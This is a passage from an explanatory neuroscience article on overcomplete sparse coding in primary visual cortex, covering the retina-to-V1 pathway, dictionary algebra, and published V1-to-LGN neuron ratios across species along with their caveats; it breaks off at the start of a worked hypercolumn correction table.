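# Overcompleteness of primary visual cortex and overcomplete sparse codes

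## Background: the path from eye to V1 and what makes a code overcomplete

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive most visual input. Signals from the eyes reach it through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus. V1 has many more neurons than there are LGN fibers supplying it. One proposed explanation is that V1 uses an overcomplete sparse code. In signal processing, a code is overcomplete if it has more elements than its input has dimensions, which allows it to describe the same image in many different ways. Of these descriptions, an overcomplete sparse code uses one in which only a few elements are active.

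### From the retina to V1

In primates, almost all the visual information that reaches the cortex travels from the retina to the LGN to V1. Lennie and Movshon (2005), in *Coding of color and form in the geniculostriate visual pathway*, judged the other routes numerically insignificant and, in most cases, probably unable to activate the cortex by themselves. V1 also receives some fibers from the pulvinar, another thalamic nucleus, and minor inputs from the amygdala, the claustrum and the nucleus basalis, but *Immunoreactivity of Vesicular Glutamate Transporter 2 Corresponds to Cytochrome Oxidase-Rich Subcompartments* lists no other major input from below the cortex. The LGN fibers are therefore a reasonable approximation of the input V1 has to encode.

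The signals begin in the photoreceptors, pass to bipolar cells and then to ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system* (Ichinose and Habib, 2022) explains how the signal splits into two streams between the photoreceptors and the bipolar cells. Photoreceptors release the transmitter glutamate in the dark and release less of it in the light. Glutamate excites OFF bipolar cells, so they are active when a spot is darker than its background. ON bipolar cells have a different receptor that makes glutamate inhibit them, so they become active when the light comes on. The two streams stay separate through the LGN and combine only in V1.

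This split matters when counting fibers because a firing rate cannot fall below zero, so an ON cell and an OFF cell that respond to the same spot can together carry one signed number for lighter or darker. The two populations are not exact mirror images, though. OFF ganglion cells have smaller receptive fields than ON cells and outnumber them, according to *Dynamics of Contrast Decrement and Increment Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, which cites earlier recordings, mostly in monkeys and cats.

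A second division applies to both ON and OFF cells. Parvocellular (P) cells carry fine detail and red–green color, and they make up at least 80% of ganglion cells in the fovea, the center of gaze, according to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*. Magnocellular (M) cells sample the image at perhaps one ninth the density of P cells, according to Lennie and Movshon's review. They respond better to fast flicker, and at low contrast their gain is about seven times that of P cells. Koniocellular (K) cells are a third, more varied group that includes neurons carrying signals from the short-wavelength, or "blue", cones.

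In the macaque, the source of most of the evidence, the LGN projects mainly to layer 4C of V1. M fibers end in the upper part of that layer, 4Cα, and P fibers in the lower part, 4Cβ. K fibers that carry blue–yellow signals bypass layer 4C and end in the upper layers, as *Chromatic micromaps in primary visual cortex* describes. The cells of layer 4C are small and very densely packed, so electrodes seldom isolate them and most cortical recordings under-represent them. Many of the recorded cells behave much like the LGN fibers that drive them. Lennie and Movshon remark that many studies and models treat layer 4C as a mere copy of the LGN, and they point to signs that its cells do more than that. To the extent that layer 4C is a copy, some of V1's extra neurons repeat the input and add nothing new to the description of the image.

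A cell's receptive field is the region of the visual scene in which light alters its firing. LGN cells have round receptive fields with a center and an opposing surround, so they respond about equally to edges of any orientation. Most V1 cells are selective for orientation, and many combine signals from the two eyes or respond mainly to one direction of motion.

Physiologists sort V1 cells into two types, simple and complex. A simple cell receives input from several LGN cells whose receptive fields lie in a row. Its own field has elongated ON and OFF regions side by side, and it fires most when a bar or edge matches this layout. To a good approximation, it takes a weighted sum of light and dark over its field, with a fixed weight for each point, and fires if the sum passes a threshold. A complex cell has ON and OFF regions that largely overlap, so its response depends little on the exact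 position of a bar within its field. The most successful models of complex cells combine several such weighted sums nonlinearly. Some cells behave in ways intermediate between the two types.

### A code as a sum of elements

Sparse coding models describe an image, or the pattern of LGN activity that it causes, as a list of D numbers, x. They build x by adding up fixed patterns:

x = Φa

Each column of the matrix Φ is one pattern, or element, and the M elements together form the dictionary. The list a holds M coefficients, each giving the amount of one element in the sum. Theorists usually interpret each coefficient as the activity of one V1 neuron. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, add a noise term to the right-hand side, so the sum has to match the image only to within some error.

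A dictionary is undercomplete if its elements do not span the input space. A single vector in a plane, for instance, can reproduce only the points along its own line. A complete dictionary has exactly D elements, all linearly independent, so every x has exactly one a. An overcomplete dictionary spans the space and has more than D elements.

Neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together, so a patch of 144 pixels may vary appreciably in far fewer than 144 independent directions. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, therefore call a code overcomplete when its elements outnumber the *effective* dimensions of the input, which can be fewer than D. In the algebra that follows, the inputs fill all D dimensions, so the number of effective dimensions equals D.

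If M is greater than D, there are nonzero lists n for which Φn = 0, so the elements cancel out when combined in those proportions. Adding any multiple of n to an exact solution a still gives x. The lists that cancel form a space of M − D dimensions, so an overcomplete code has infinitely many exact solutions for every input. The dictionary alone does not determine which cells should be active, or how strongly. That requires a further rule, and the choice of rule matters a great deal.

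### Three vectors in a plane

The smallest useful example has D = 2 and M = 3. Take three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), φ₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Mathematicians call this set the Mercedes-Benz frame, after the car badge, and *Parseval frames with n+1 vectors in R^n* (2013) gives it in these coordinates. The three vectors sum to zero, so adding the same constant t to all three coefficients does not change x. Since M − D = 1, no other change to the coefficients leaves x the same.

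Now let the input be φ₁ itself. One exact description is obvious: one unit of φ₁ and nothing else, or (1, 0, 0). Every other exact description has the form (1 + t, t, t). Some members of the family look like this:

| t | Coefficients | Number active | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1/3 | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | 3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
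| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Least squares, the traditional rule, takes the solution with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is (1 + t)² + 2t², or 3t² + 2t + 1, which is lowest at t = −1/3. The solution is then (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), with all three elements active even though the input exactly matches one of them. The alternative is to minimize the sum of absolute values, |1 + t| + 2|t|. This sum falls as t rises from −1 to 0 and increases after that, so the minimum is at t = 0 and the solution is (1, 0, 0).

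Least squares spreads the activity because splitting one large coefficient into several smaller ones reduces the sum of squares. Splitting a coefficient does not reduce the penalty when it is the sum of absolute values.

The least-squares coefficients can also be computed in a way that is closer to what a simple cell does. Multiplying the input φ₁ point by point with each element and adding up the products gives the inner products (1, −1/2, −1/2). Using these as coefficients produces 3/2 times φ₁. Every input in the plane is scaled up by this same factor, which *Vector Space and Matrix Methods in Signal and System Theory* (2019) gives as the "frame bound" for three such vectors. Dividing the inner products by 3/2 yields (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) again. So for this dictionary each least-squares coefficient is a fixed multiple of a weighted sum over the input, and each unit can compute its own without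 any signal from the others.

Least-squares coefficients add when inputs add, but coefficients chosen by the rule of absolute values do not. The rule gives (1, 0, 0) for φ₁ and (0, 1, 0) for φ₂. When the two are presented together, the input is φ₁ + φ₂, which equals −φ₃, so the rule gives (0, 0, −1), and only the third unit is active. Computing one unit's coefficient also requires information about the other units. For any input in the plane, the best t makes the middle value of the three coefficients zero, so the rule never needs more than two active elements.

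Lewicki and Olshausen derive both rules from assumptions about how the coefficients are distributed. If the coefficients follow a bell curve and there is no noise, the most probable a is the least-squares solution, which is a linear function of the image. If they follow a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, the most probable a minimizes a weighted sum of the squared error and the coefficients' absolute values. Minimizing this sum in effect selects a complete subset of the dictionary for each image and sets the remaining coefficients to zero.

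Olshausen and Field saw a link to physiology, because simple cells depart slightly from pure weighted summation and an overcomplete sparse code predicts departures from it. This is suggestive but weak evidence on its own, because V1 has other sources of nonlinearity. Lennie and Movshon describe one, a contrast gain control that divides each cell's response by the pooled activity of its neighbors. It accounts for several of the main failures of the linear model without invoking sparseness.

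### Overcomplete, redundant and sparse

Discussions of V1 often conflate three properties that are distinct in the example. A code is overcomplete if it has many elements relative to the input's dimensions. It is redundant if its elements are correlated, meaning that the patterns resemble one another and their inner products are far from zero. It is sparse if few coefficients are nonzero for any one input. *Vector Space and Matrix Methods in Signal and System Theory* instead calls a frame redundant whenever its vectors are linearly dependent, making "redundant" a synonym for "overcomplete". Since "overcomplete" already has that meaning, it is more useful to reserve "redundant" for correlation.

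A code can be redundant without being overcomplete. In *A Short Course on Frame Theory*, Morgenshtern and Bölcskei (2011) give the example of (1, 0) and (1/√2, 1/√2), two unit vectors 45 degrees apart. Their inner product is about 0.71, so they overlap heavily. But because they are two independent vectors in a two-dimensional space, each input has exactly one description.

An overcomplete dictionary can also have only weak correlations between its elements. Some correlation is unavoidable, because the elements cannot all be perpendicular once M exceeds D. For example, image patches of 8 by 8 pixels have D = 64. A dictionary for them could contain 64 elements that each light up a single pixel, plus the 64 mutually perpendicular patterns known as Walsh functions, in which every pixel has the value 1/8 or −1/8. That makes 128 elements, twice as many as the dimensions, but no two have an inner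 product larger than 1/8 in absolute value. Pair by pair, this dictionary is much less redundant than Morgenshtern and Bölcskei's complete pair.

Overcompleteness also does not make a code sparse. With the three vectors in the plane, least squares makes every element active for almost every input. A large bank of simple cells that only computed weighted sums would likewise produce many correlated responses, with no selection among the cells.

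A code can just as easily be sparse without being overcomplete. Coding photographs of a night sky pixel by pixel takes exactly one coefficient per pixel, and most of the coefficients are zero because most of the sky is black. The sparseness comes from the match between the dictionary and the images, so the same code applied to a photograph of a forest would have hardly any zeros.

### What the question about V1 involves

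Olshausen and Field posed their proposal as a question in the subtitle of their 1997 paper: "a strategy employed by V1?" Counting neurons does little to answer it. The count gives at most an uncertain value for M, since layer 4C may partly duplicate the input and a complex cell, built from several weighted sums, does not correspond to a single column of Φ. Calling V1 overcomplete also requires comparing the count with the effective dimension of the input, and the number of fibers is a doubtful guide to that dimension when ON and OFF cells share one. Whether the code is sparse depends on how many cells are active at a time, which a cell count does not measure.

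To explain V1's overcompleteness by sparse coding, we also need to show that the extra elements benefit the code enough to explain why an animal would grow and feed the cells. One possible benefit, proposed by Lewicki and Sejnowski in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, is that an overcomplete dictionary can approximate the statistical distribution of the data more closely than a complete one. Zhaoping (2014), in *V1 and information coding*, doubts that efficiency is the explanation. Most of the redundancy in natural images, in the statistical sense that one pixel predicts another, lies in the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the retina removes much of it before the signal reaches the cortex. The remaining redundancy is mostly higher-order structure, which Zhaoping argues contains much of the useful information about the objects in a scene.

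## Counting V1 neurons and their thalamic inputs

Published ratios of V1 neurons to LGN neurons range from about 6:1 in mice to 356:1 in humans, partly because species differ and partly because authors count different things. Some count every neuron in V1, while others count a single layer or only the fibers that leave the area. Papers have also repeated several of the best-known ratios without giving the counts behind them.

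### How anatomists estimate the numbers

Anatomists estimate the number of neurons in macaque V1 by counting cells in small samples and scaling up. They can multiply the density of cells by the volume of the tissue, or count the neurons in a narrow column through the full thickness of the cortex and scale up by its surface area. Stevens (2001) used 195,000 neurons under each square millimeter of primate V1, which allows for 18% shrinkage of the tissue. *Cortical adaptation of the night monkey to a nocturnal niche environment* gives the area of macaque V1 as about 1,160 square millimeters per hemisphere. Multiplying the two gives about 226 million neurons per hemisphere.

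An error in either factor produces a proportional error in the total. The area estimate has a spread of 181 square millimeters, which alone moves the total between about 191 and 262 million. The density comes from a 1980 study, which also reported that primates have 2.5 times as many neurons under a square millimeter of visual cortex as other mammals. Researchers argued over that finding for decades. *Predicting visual acuity from the structure of visual cortex* (Srinivasan, Carlo and Stevens, 2015) repeated the work with modern stereology, a set of sampling rules that give every cell the same chance of being counted, and confirmed the difference.

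Another method, the isotropic fractionator, avoids measuring density. The investigator grinds a piece of brain into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, stirs it until it is uniform, and counts the neuronal nuclei in a few drops. In the flow fractionator, a machine does the counting. The optical fractionator is the stereological method, in which a person at a microscope counts cells in a known fraction of the tissue. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* compared all three on chimpanzee V1 and found consistent results, provided that the investigator can identify the area accurately. If two laboratories place the border of V1 differently, their totals will differ whichever method they use.

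For a small piece of V1, what matters is how many LGN cells serve the same part of the visual field. The link is the cortical magnification factor, the number of millimeters of V1 that serve one degree of the field. *Contrast response in a comprehensive network model of macaque V1* gives a worked example for magnocellular (M) cells at an eccentricity of 5 degrees, meaning 5 degrees away from the center of gaze:

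1. The macaque retina has about 3,500 M ganglion cells per square millimeter there, and one degree of the field covers 0.2 millimeters of retina. That makes 3,500 × 0.04, or 140 cells per square degree.
2. The magnification factor is about 2 millimeters per degree. A hypercolumn, the patch of V1 that analyzes all orientations at one place in the image, measures about 0.5 by 0.5 millimeters, so it serves 0.25 by 0.25 degrees, or 1/16 of a square degree.
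3. Dividing 140 by 16 gives about 9 M cells per hypercolumn. Starting from the LGN instead, with about 160 M cells per square degree between 5 and 10 degrees, gives 10.

*A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* has formulas for the number of LGN neurons per square degree at any eccentricity E:

Parvocellular: 1,011,688 × (2.9144 + E)^(−2.6798)

Magnocellular: 2,620.2 × (5.5638 + (E − 1.8322)²)^(−0.8012)

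At 3 degrees eccentricity, the estimated counts per square degree are about 8,600 parvocellular (P) and 560 magnocellular (M) cells, or roughly 9,000 in total. At 5 degrees, they are about 3,960 and 290, or 4,250 in total. With a magnification factor of 2 millimeters per degree, one square degree at 5 degrees occupies 4 square millimeters of V1, which contain 780,000 neurons at Stevens's density. That is about 184 V1 neurons for each P or M cell. The ratio is rough because the measurements come from different laboratories and different animals, but it includes all V1 neurons and all P and M cells.

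Tracers remove the need for a magnification factor. LGN axons take up a tracer injected into V1 and carry it back to their cell bodies. Some tracers then cross the synapse and label the retinal ganglion cells too. In *The overrepresentation of the fovea and adjacent retina in the striate cortex*, Azzopardi and Cowey injected such a tracer into the V1 of three macaques, in a ring around the part that represents the fovea. The labeled ganglion cells formed a matching ring on the retina, at an average eccentricity of 8.6 degrees. They could then use the same boundary to separate central from peripheral cells in the retina, the LGN and V1.

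### Where the published ratios come from

The most complete set of totals for the macaque comes from the neuroscientist Horace Barlow. *A Fast Contour Detection Model Inspired by Biological Mechanisms* (Kang, Kong and colleagues, 2018) reproduces his figures of 1.1 million ganglion cells, 1.1 to 2.3 million LGN cells, and 130 to 235 million V1 cells. These ranges put the ratio of V1 cells to LGN cells between 57:1 and 214:1. Kang and colleagues do not explain how the cells were counted. The V1 total probably refers to one hemisphere, because the estimate of 226 million from density and area falls inside Barlow's range. Dividing it by the LGN cells of both sides would wrongly halve the ratio.

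The 25:1 ratio has a different numerator, which Baldi and Vershynin (2021) explain in *A Theory of Capacity and Sparse Neural Encoding*. It compares the number of axons leaving cat V1 with the number entering it from the LGN. Olshausen states in his lecture slides, *What I think the other 85% is doing*, that cat V1 is overcomplete by approximately this factor. Zhu and Rozell (2015), in *Modeling Inhibitory Interneurons in Efficient Sensory Coding Models*, give a single range of 25:1 to 50:1 for cats and primates, while Olshausen has elsewhere assigned the 50:1 to primates. None of these authors gives the fiber counts, and Zhu and Rozell take their range from one earlier source, so the repetition adds little evidence.

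A third group of estimates is for the hypercolumn. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023) says that about 30 LGN neurons send axons to a macaque hypercolumn with about 3,000 excitatory and 1,000 inhibitory neurons. That is a ratio of 133:1, or 100:1 for the excitatory neurons alone. It cites Lund, Angelucci and Bressloff (2003), Angelucci and Sainsbury (2006), and Chariker, Shapley and Young (2016) for these figures. The last of these describes a computer model, and a later paper on that model, *A case study in the functional consequences of scaling the sizes*, says that the 4,000 neurons are only those in layer 4Cα, the part of the input layer that receives M fibers. The ratio therefore omits all the other layers of V1 from the numerator and the P cells from the denominator.

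The 30 neurons here also conflict with the 10 from the worked example. A likely reason is that each LGN axon branches over more than one hypercolumn. If a typical axon reached three, each hypercolumn would receive fibers from 30 cells even though there were only 10 cells per hypercolumn. The 10 is the better denominator for an expansion ratio, because using 30 would count the same cell several times. The ratio then rises to 400:1, but it is sensitive to the M density. At exactly 5 degrees, the formula gives 290 M cells per square degree, which would put about 18 in each hypercolumn and lower the ratio to about 220:1.

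One thin layer can have a ratio as high as the whole of V1 because both counts in the ratio are smaller by a similar factor. The layer's 4,000 cells in a quarter of a square millimeter amount to 16,000 per square millimeter, about 8% of the neurons in the full thickness of V1 at Stevens's density. M cells are about 7% of the LGN cells at that eccentricity.

For the mouse, Baldi and Vershynin give about 20,000 LGN neurons that project to the cortex, citing a 2018 count by Evangelio and colleagues, and 120,000 to 215,000 V1 neurons, citing Srinivasan and colleagues and earlier work. The ratio of V1 neurons to LGN neurons is therefore 6:1 to 11:1. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* reports many more V1 neurons, 475,913 ± 136,968 in one hemisphere. If the 20,000 LGN neurons are also from one hemisphere, the ratio rises to about 24:1. Different borders for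 V1 might explain part of the gap. With either V1 count, the expansion is much smaller in the mouse than in the macaque.

### Cells, layers and fibers

Even with exact counts, the ratios would differ because authors must choose which V1 cells to include. Zhu and Rozell, for example, give inhibitory cells a local role in V1's circuits and regard only the excitatory cells as the code that other areas read. Recent estimates suggest there are six or seven excitatory cells for each inhibitory one. Excluding the inhibitory cells would lower Barlow's range from 57:1–214:1 to about 48:1–187:1, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the totals.

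Counting output fibers can make a much larger difference, because it also excludes excitatory cells whose axons stay inside V1. If the macaque's fiber ratio is 50:1 and each projecting cell sends out one axon, between 23% and 88% of V1 neurons would have to project out of V1, depending on which value in Barlow's range is correct. Almost any fiber count would fit within those limits, so neither ratio is much of a check on the other.

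Westover and Anderson's *Layer 4C in monkey V1 may linearize the output of the LGN* cites an estimate that each LGN fiber in the monkey branches to contact 30 to 100 cells in layer 4C. This equals the ratio of 4C cells to LGN fibers only if each cell receives one fiber. If each received two, the ratio would be 15 to 50. Westover and Anderson also note that the cat lacks this densely packed layer but has a smaller fan-out, of 4 to 10, within the LGN. Some of the cat's expansion therefore happens before the signal reaches V1 and is not counted in a ratio of V1 outputs to LGN inputs.

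The choice of denominator can matter just as much. Besides giving a ratio of 50:1 for fibers, Olshausen has described V1 as having 100,000 neurons per square millimeter, serving a 14 by 14 array of retinal samples. With 196 samples, that is about 510:1. This ratio is ten times higher partly because it includes neurons that send no fiber out of V1. The 196 samples also seem too few to be individual LGN cells. At 5 degrees, the formulas imply about 1,060 LGN neurons for each square millimeter of macaque V1. The LGN has separate ON and OFF cells for each eye, and if all four kinds at one place in the image count as a single sample, the 1,060 neurons make about 265 samples. This is close enough to 196 to suggest that Olshausen's array counts places in the image. His neuron density is about half of Stevens's value for primates, 195,000 per square millimeter, which would give a ratio near 1,000:1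 with the same array.

| Species | Numerator | Denominator | Ratio | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | All V1 neurons, 130–235 million | LGN neurons, 1.1–2.3 million | 57:1–214:1 | Barlow's totals, method not given | Kang and colleagues |
| Macaque, at 5° | All V1 neurons, 780,000 per square degree | P and M cells of the LGN, 4,250 per square degree | 184:1 | Densities matched to the visual field | Calculated from Stevens and the LGN formulas |
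| Macaque, layer 4Cα | 4,000 neurons per hypercolumn | 30 LGN neurons sending axons there | 133:1 | Earlier anatomy and modeling | Rentzeperis and colleagues |
| Macaque, layer 4Cα at 5° | 4,000 neurons per hypercolumn | 10 M cells | 400:1 | Densities matched to the visual field | *Contrast response in a comprehensive network model of macaque V1* |
| Cat | Axons leaving V1 | Axons entering from the LGN | 25:1 | Not given | Baldi and Vershynin |
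| Cat and primates | Output fibers | Input fibers | 25:1–50:1 | Not given | Zhu and Rozell |
| Not specified | 100,000 V1 neurons per square millimeter | 196 retinal samples | 510:1 | Not given | Olshausen |
| Mouse | V1 neurons, 120,000–215,000 | 20,000 LGN projection neurons | 6:1–11:1 | Separate published counts | Baldi and Vershynin |
| Mouse | V1 neurons, about 476,000 | 20,000 LGN projection neurons | 24:1 | Count by cortical area | *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* |
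| Tarsier | All V1 neurons | All LGN neurons | 87:1 | Inferred from volumes | Stevens |
| Human | All V1 neurons | All LGN neurons | 356:1 | Inferred from volumes | Stevens |

### From the center of gaze to the periphery

The ratio varies across the visual field, so a single figure for the whole of V1 is an average. V1 devotes much more tissue to the center of gaze than to the periphery. Ganglion cells are also much denser at the center, so the simplest explanation is that each ganglion cell gets an equal share of cortex. Anatomists call this peripheral scaling.

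Azzopardi and Cowey tested peripheral scaling by working out what proportion of neurons lay inside the marked boundary at each stage of the pathway. Under peripheral scaling, this proportion should stay the same from retina to cortex. Instead, the central region's share in V1 was two to three times larger than the distribution of ganglion cells could explain. Some of the extra expansion arose between the retina and the LGN, and the rest between the LGN and V1.

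The formulas for LGN density agree with the first part of this result. At 5 degrees they give 4,250 LGN neurons per square degree, compared with 3,000 ganglion cells in the data that *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* uses. At 2 degrees they give about 14,900, compared with 8,500. The number of LGN neurons per ganglion cell rises from about 1.4 at 5 degrees to about 1.7 at 2 degrees.

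*A simpler primate brain*, a review of the marmoset's visual system, allows a rough check of the step from LGN to V1 as well. It puts the marmoset's peak magnification factor at 4 to 5 millimeters per degree, about 40% of the macaque's. The macaque's peak would then be 10 to 12.5 millimeters per degree, or 100 to 156 square millimeters of V1 per square degree. At Stevens's density, that area holds 20 to 30 million neurons. The formulas give about 58,000 LGN neurons per square degree at the center, so there would be about 340 to 530 V1 neurons for each LGN neuron, compared with 184 at 5 degrees. Small errors could change this estimate a lot, because the magnification factor is squared and the LGN formula is steepest at the center. But the higher ratio at the center agrees in direction with the tracer experiment. The review also reports that the fovea takes up far more of V1 than ganglion cell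 density predicts, probably because the pathways that serve it fan out more.

Most of the hypercolumn estimates apply at 5 degrees, where the ratio is probably well below its peak.

### Stevens's scaling law

The ratio also varies from one primate species to another, and Stevens found a regular pattern in the variation. He compared 23 species of haplorhines, the group that includes tarsiers, monkeys, apes and humans, whose brain volumes ran from 3.4 cubic centimeters in the tarsier to 1,252 in humans. If n is the number of LGN neurons in millions and N the number of V1 neurons in millions, the relation is

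N = 161 n^(3/2)

The best-fitting exponent was 1.54 ± 0.07, which Stevens took to be 3/2. A species with 1 million LGN neurons would have 161 million in V1, a ratio of 161:1. Doubling the LGN to 2 million multiplies the V1 neurons by 2^(3/2), or about 2.83, to 455 million, and raises the ratio to 228:1. The ratio grows as the square root of the number of LGN neurons, so doubling the ratio takes four times as many LGN neurons. Humans have about 17 times as many LGN neurons as tarsiers by this formula, which accounts for the fourfold difference between the human ratio of 356:1 and the tarsier ratio of 87:1.

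Stevens's explanation starts from the resolution of the image. He takes the LGN to have roughly as many neurons as the retina has ganglion cells, citing, among others, a 1987 study by Schein and de Monasterio. These n LGN cells sample a two-dimensional image, so the number of samples along any line grows as √n. For V1 to match that resolution, the number of hypercolumns has to grow in proportion to n. Which neurons fire within a hypercolumn also signals the orientation of a line at that place in the image. An eye that can resolve shorter lengths can also resolve smaller angles, because an angle corresponds to the length of an arc at a fixed radius. To keep this angular precision, each hypercolumn needs a number of neurons proportional to √n, so V1 as a whole needs a number proportional to n × √n, or n^(3/2). V1 thus turns a two-dimensional map into a three-dimensional one, with orientation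 as the third dimension and the same resolution along each.

This argument gives an exponent of 3/2 only if orientation is the one feature whose resolution improves in proportion to the eye's. The exponent would be 1 with no such feature and 2 with two. Stevens argues that most other features do not improve this way. V1 appears to represent the choice of eye and the direction of motion with two populations of neurons each, and these can remain a constant fraction of the total. But V1 may map spatial frequency, the fineness of a striped pattern, continuously, so Stevens has to assume that its resolution does not improve with brain size, which he considers probable.

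A more basic difficulty is that Stevens did not count V1 neurons in the 23 species. He combined three relations, each a power law:

- V1 volume grows as LGN volume to the power 1.125.
- LGN neurons grow as LGN volume to the power 0.659.
- V1 neurons grow as V1 volume to the power 0.902.

The final exponent is 1.125 × 0.902/0.659, or 1.54. If the LGN doubles in volume, the number of V1 neurons increases by a factor of 2.02, while the number of LGN neurons increases by a factor of only 1.58. Most of the exponent's excess over 1 therefore depends on large LGNs being less densely packed with neurons than small ones, a finding Stevens took from a 1967 doctoral thesis. If the LGN exponent were 0.8 instead of 0.659, the final exponent would fall to 1.27. Stevens gives an uncertainty of ±0.057 for the first exponent and ±0.06 for the second. If those errors are independent, they imply an uncertainty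 of about ±0.16 for the final exponent, twice the figure he reports. An exponent of 1 would still be unlikely, but the data would also be consistent with other exponents near 3/2.

The relation for V1 has its own weakness, because it assumes the same 195,000 neurons under every square millimeter of V1 in all 23 species and allows only for a slightly thicker cortex in larger brains. Stevens also showed that 24 human specimens, whose V1 and LGN sizes vary severalfold, follow the same trend as the species, after he rescaled their volumes so that the averages matched the human point in the other data set. But volumes alone can't be used to test the conversion from volume to neurons, on which the exponent mostly depends.

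Later work supports the general trend. Collins, Leitch and colleagues (2012), in *Faster scaling of visual neurons in cortical areas relative to subcortical structures*, estimated neuron numbers in 11 nonhuman primates and found that V1 gains neurons much faster than the LGN as brains get larger. Finlay, Charvet and colleagues (2014), in *Scaling the primate lateral geniculate nucleus*, added stereological LGN counts for five New World species, which could help replace the 1967 data.

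Collins and colleagues' results also suggest another interpretation of the law. V1 holds a fairly constant share of cortical neurons, about 36%, across the species they studied, so it grows in step with the rest of the cortex. In the auditory pathway, cortical neurons similarly increase relative to subcortical ones. Stevens had noted that the volume of the whole neocortex rises with that of the thalamus at about the same rate as V1 rises with the LGN. He suggested that every cortical area might add one finely resolved feature to a map, as V1 adds orientation. But the same pattern would appear if larger primate brains produced more cortex for each thalamic neuron regardless of what each area does, and then the size of V1 would need no explanation specific to vision.

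## Why a ratio of cell counts is not yet a measure of overcompleteness

The usual argument from anatomy divides the number of V1 neurons by the number of LGN fibers and takes the result as the overcompleteness ratio of V1's code. It rests on three premises:

1. Every input fiber is one dimension of the input.
2. Every V1 neuron is one element of the code.
3. V1 activity describes the current thalamic input and nothing else.

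None of them holds exactly. The errors run in different directions, so an expansion ratio of 100:1 could correspond to an overcompleteness ratio well above or well below 100.

### Fibers and dimensions

Image patches are the clearest case of an input with fewer effective dimensions than channels. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland (2009), in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images*, trained dictionaries on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 numbers each. Before training, they filtered the photographs to remove the finest detail and even out the variance of what remained, which left about 100 independent dimensions in a patch. Their largest dictionary had 1,024 elements, so it is 4 times overcomplete relative to the pixels and about 10 times relative to the effective dimensions. They use the latter figure.

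LGN fibers can supply less than one usable dimension each for a similar reason. Suppose the firing rates of two fibers have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95. Their sum then accounts for 97.5% of the total variance and their difference for 2.5%. If noise in the fibers is much larger than that 2.5%, the pair supplies only one usable dimension.

According to *A theory of cortical map formation in the visual brain*, macaques and humans sample each point of the visual field with many thalamic fibers whose receptive fields overlap, while mice sample it more sparsely. If the overlapping fibers fire in a correlated way, the fiber count would be most misleading in the species with the largest expansion ratios, and their codes would be more overcomplete than the ratios suggest. But overlapping receptive fields do not guarantee correlated firing, because the retina removes much of the correlation.

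ON and OFF cells reduce the number of dimensions further. If every fiber belonged to a perfect ON–OFF pair that carried one signed number, a million fibers would carry only half a million dimensions, and the ratio would double. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because the two populations do not match cell for cell.

Time has the opposite effect. V1 cells respond to a fiber's recent history, and they weight that history differently. Let r₁ be a fiber's average rate over the last 50 milliseconds and r₂ its average over the 50 milliseconds before that. One cell might respond to r₁ + r₂ and another to r₁ − r₂, which is large when the light has just changed. Neither value determines the other, so one fiber supplies two dimensions.

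A third cell that responded to another mixture of r₁ and r₂ would not add a third dimension. A third dimension would require cells that distinguish shorter time intervals or respond to earlier input, and the fiber's firing rate would have to change fast enough to differ between intervals. When the image on the retina is still, r₁ and r₂ are nearly equal, so the second dimension almost disappears. Dictionaries trained on still patches therefore leave out these temporal dimensions.

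### Neurons and elements

The simplest problem with the numerator is that it includes inhibitory cells, which Zhu and Rozell leave out of the code.

Another problem is that coefficients in most sparse coding models can be negative, while firing rates cannot. A model can handle this by giving each coefficient two cells, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. V1 would then have half as many elements as excitatory cells. If the LGN fibers also come in such pairs, the number of inputs is halved too, and the ratio stays the same.

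The other way is to allow only positive coefficients and treat every cell as an element of its own. A ratio above 1 then means something different, because positive coefficients can reach every point of a D-dimensional space only if there are at least D + 1 elements. The three vectors in the plane from the background section are just enough, because adding a large enough constant to all three coefficients makes them positive without changing the point they describe. Their overcompleteness ratio is 3/2, but removing any one of them would leave some inputs without a description. A code built from opposite pairs needs 2D elements for the same reason. Ratios up to 2 may therefore reflect only the fact that cells cannot fire at negative rates.

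Near-copies also inflate the count. Two cells with almost the same receptive field add little more than one pattern to the dictionary, though averaging them might reduce noise. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (2026) analyzed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 V1 neurons in each of five mice, which watched gratings tilted at 43 to 47 degrees. Information about the tilt kept growing as the analysis included more neurons, with no sign of a limit. Cells that shared both their signal and their noise would not have added information, but copies with independent noise would have, so the result does not show that every cell is a new element. The gratings also differed only in tilt, so the extra cells added precision along a single dimension.

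Finally, many V1 cells receive their visual input from other V1 cells. In the macaque, *Convergence of magno- and parvocellular pathways in layer 4B* (1996) found that most cells of layer 4B receive input from cells in both halves of layer 4C. In the cat, *A strong direct link from the layer 3/4 border to layer 6* traced a direct connection between two later stages. A count of all V1 neurons adds these stages together. If 30 fibers fed three successive layers of 30 cells, with signals passed on one to one, the expansion ratio would be 3:1 even though the code at each stage was only complete. Real layers also recombine signals, so later cells can contribute new patterns. But those patterns describe the previous layer's activity, and x = Φa has only one layer.

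### A worked correction for one hypercolumn

The figures of 4,000 cells and 30 fibers for layer 4Cα in a macaque hypercolumn are small enough to correct step by step.

| Step | Elements | Input dimensions | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every cell and fiber | 4,000 | 30 | 133:1 | Estimates from anatomy and modeling |
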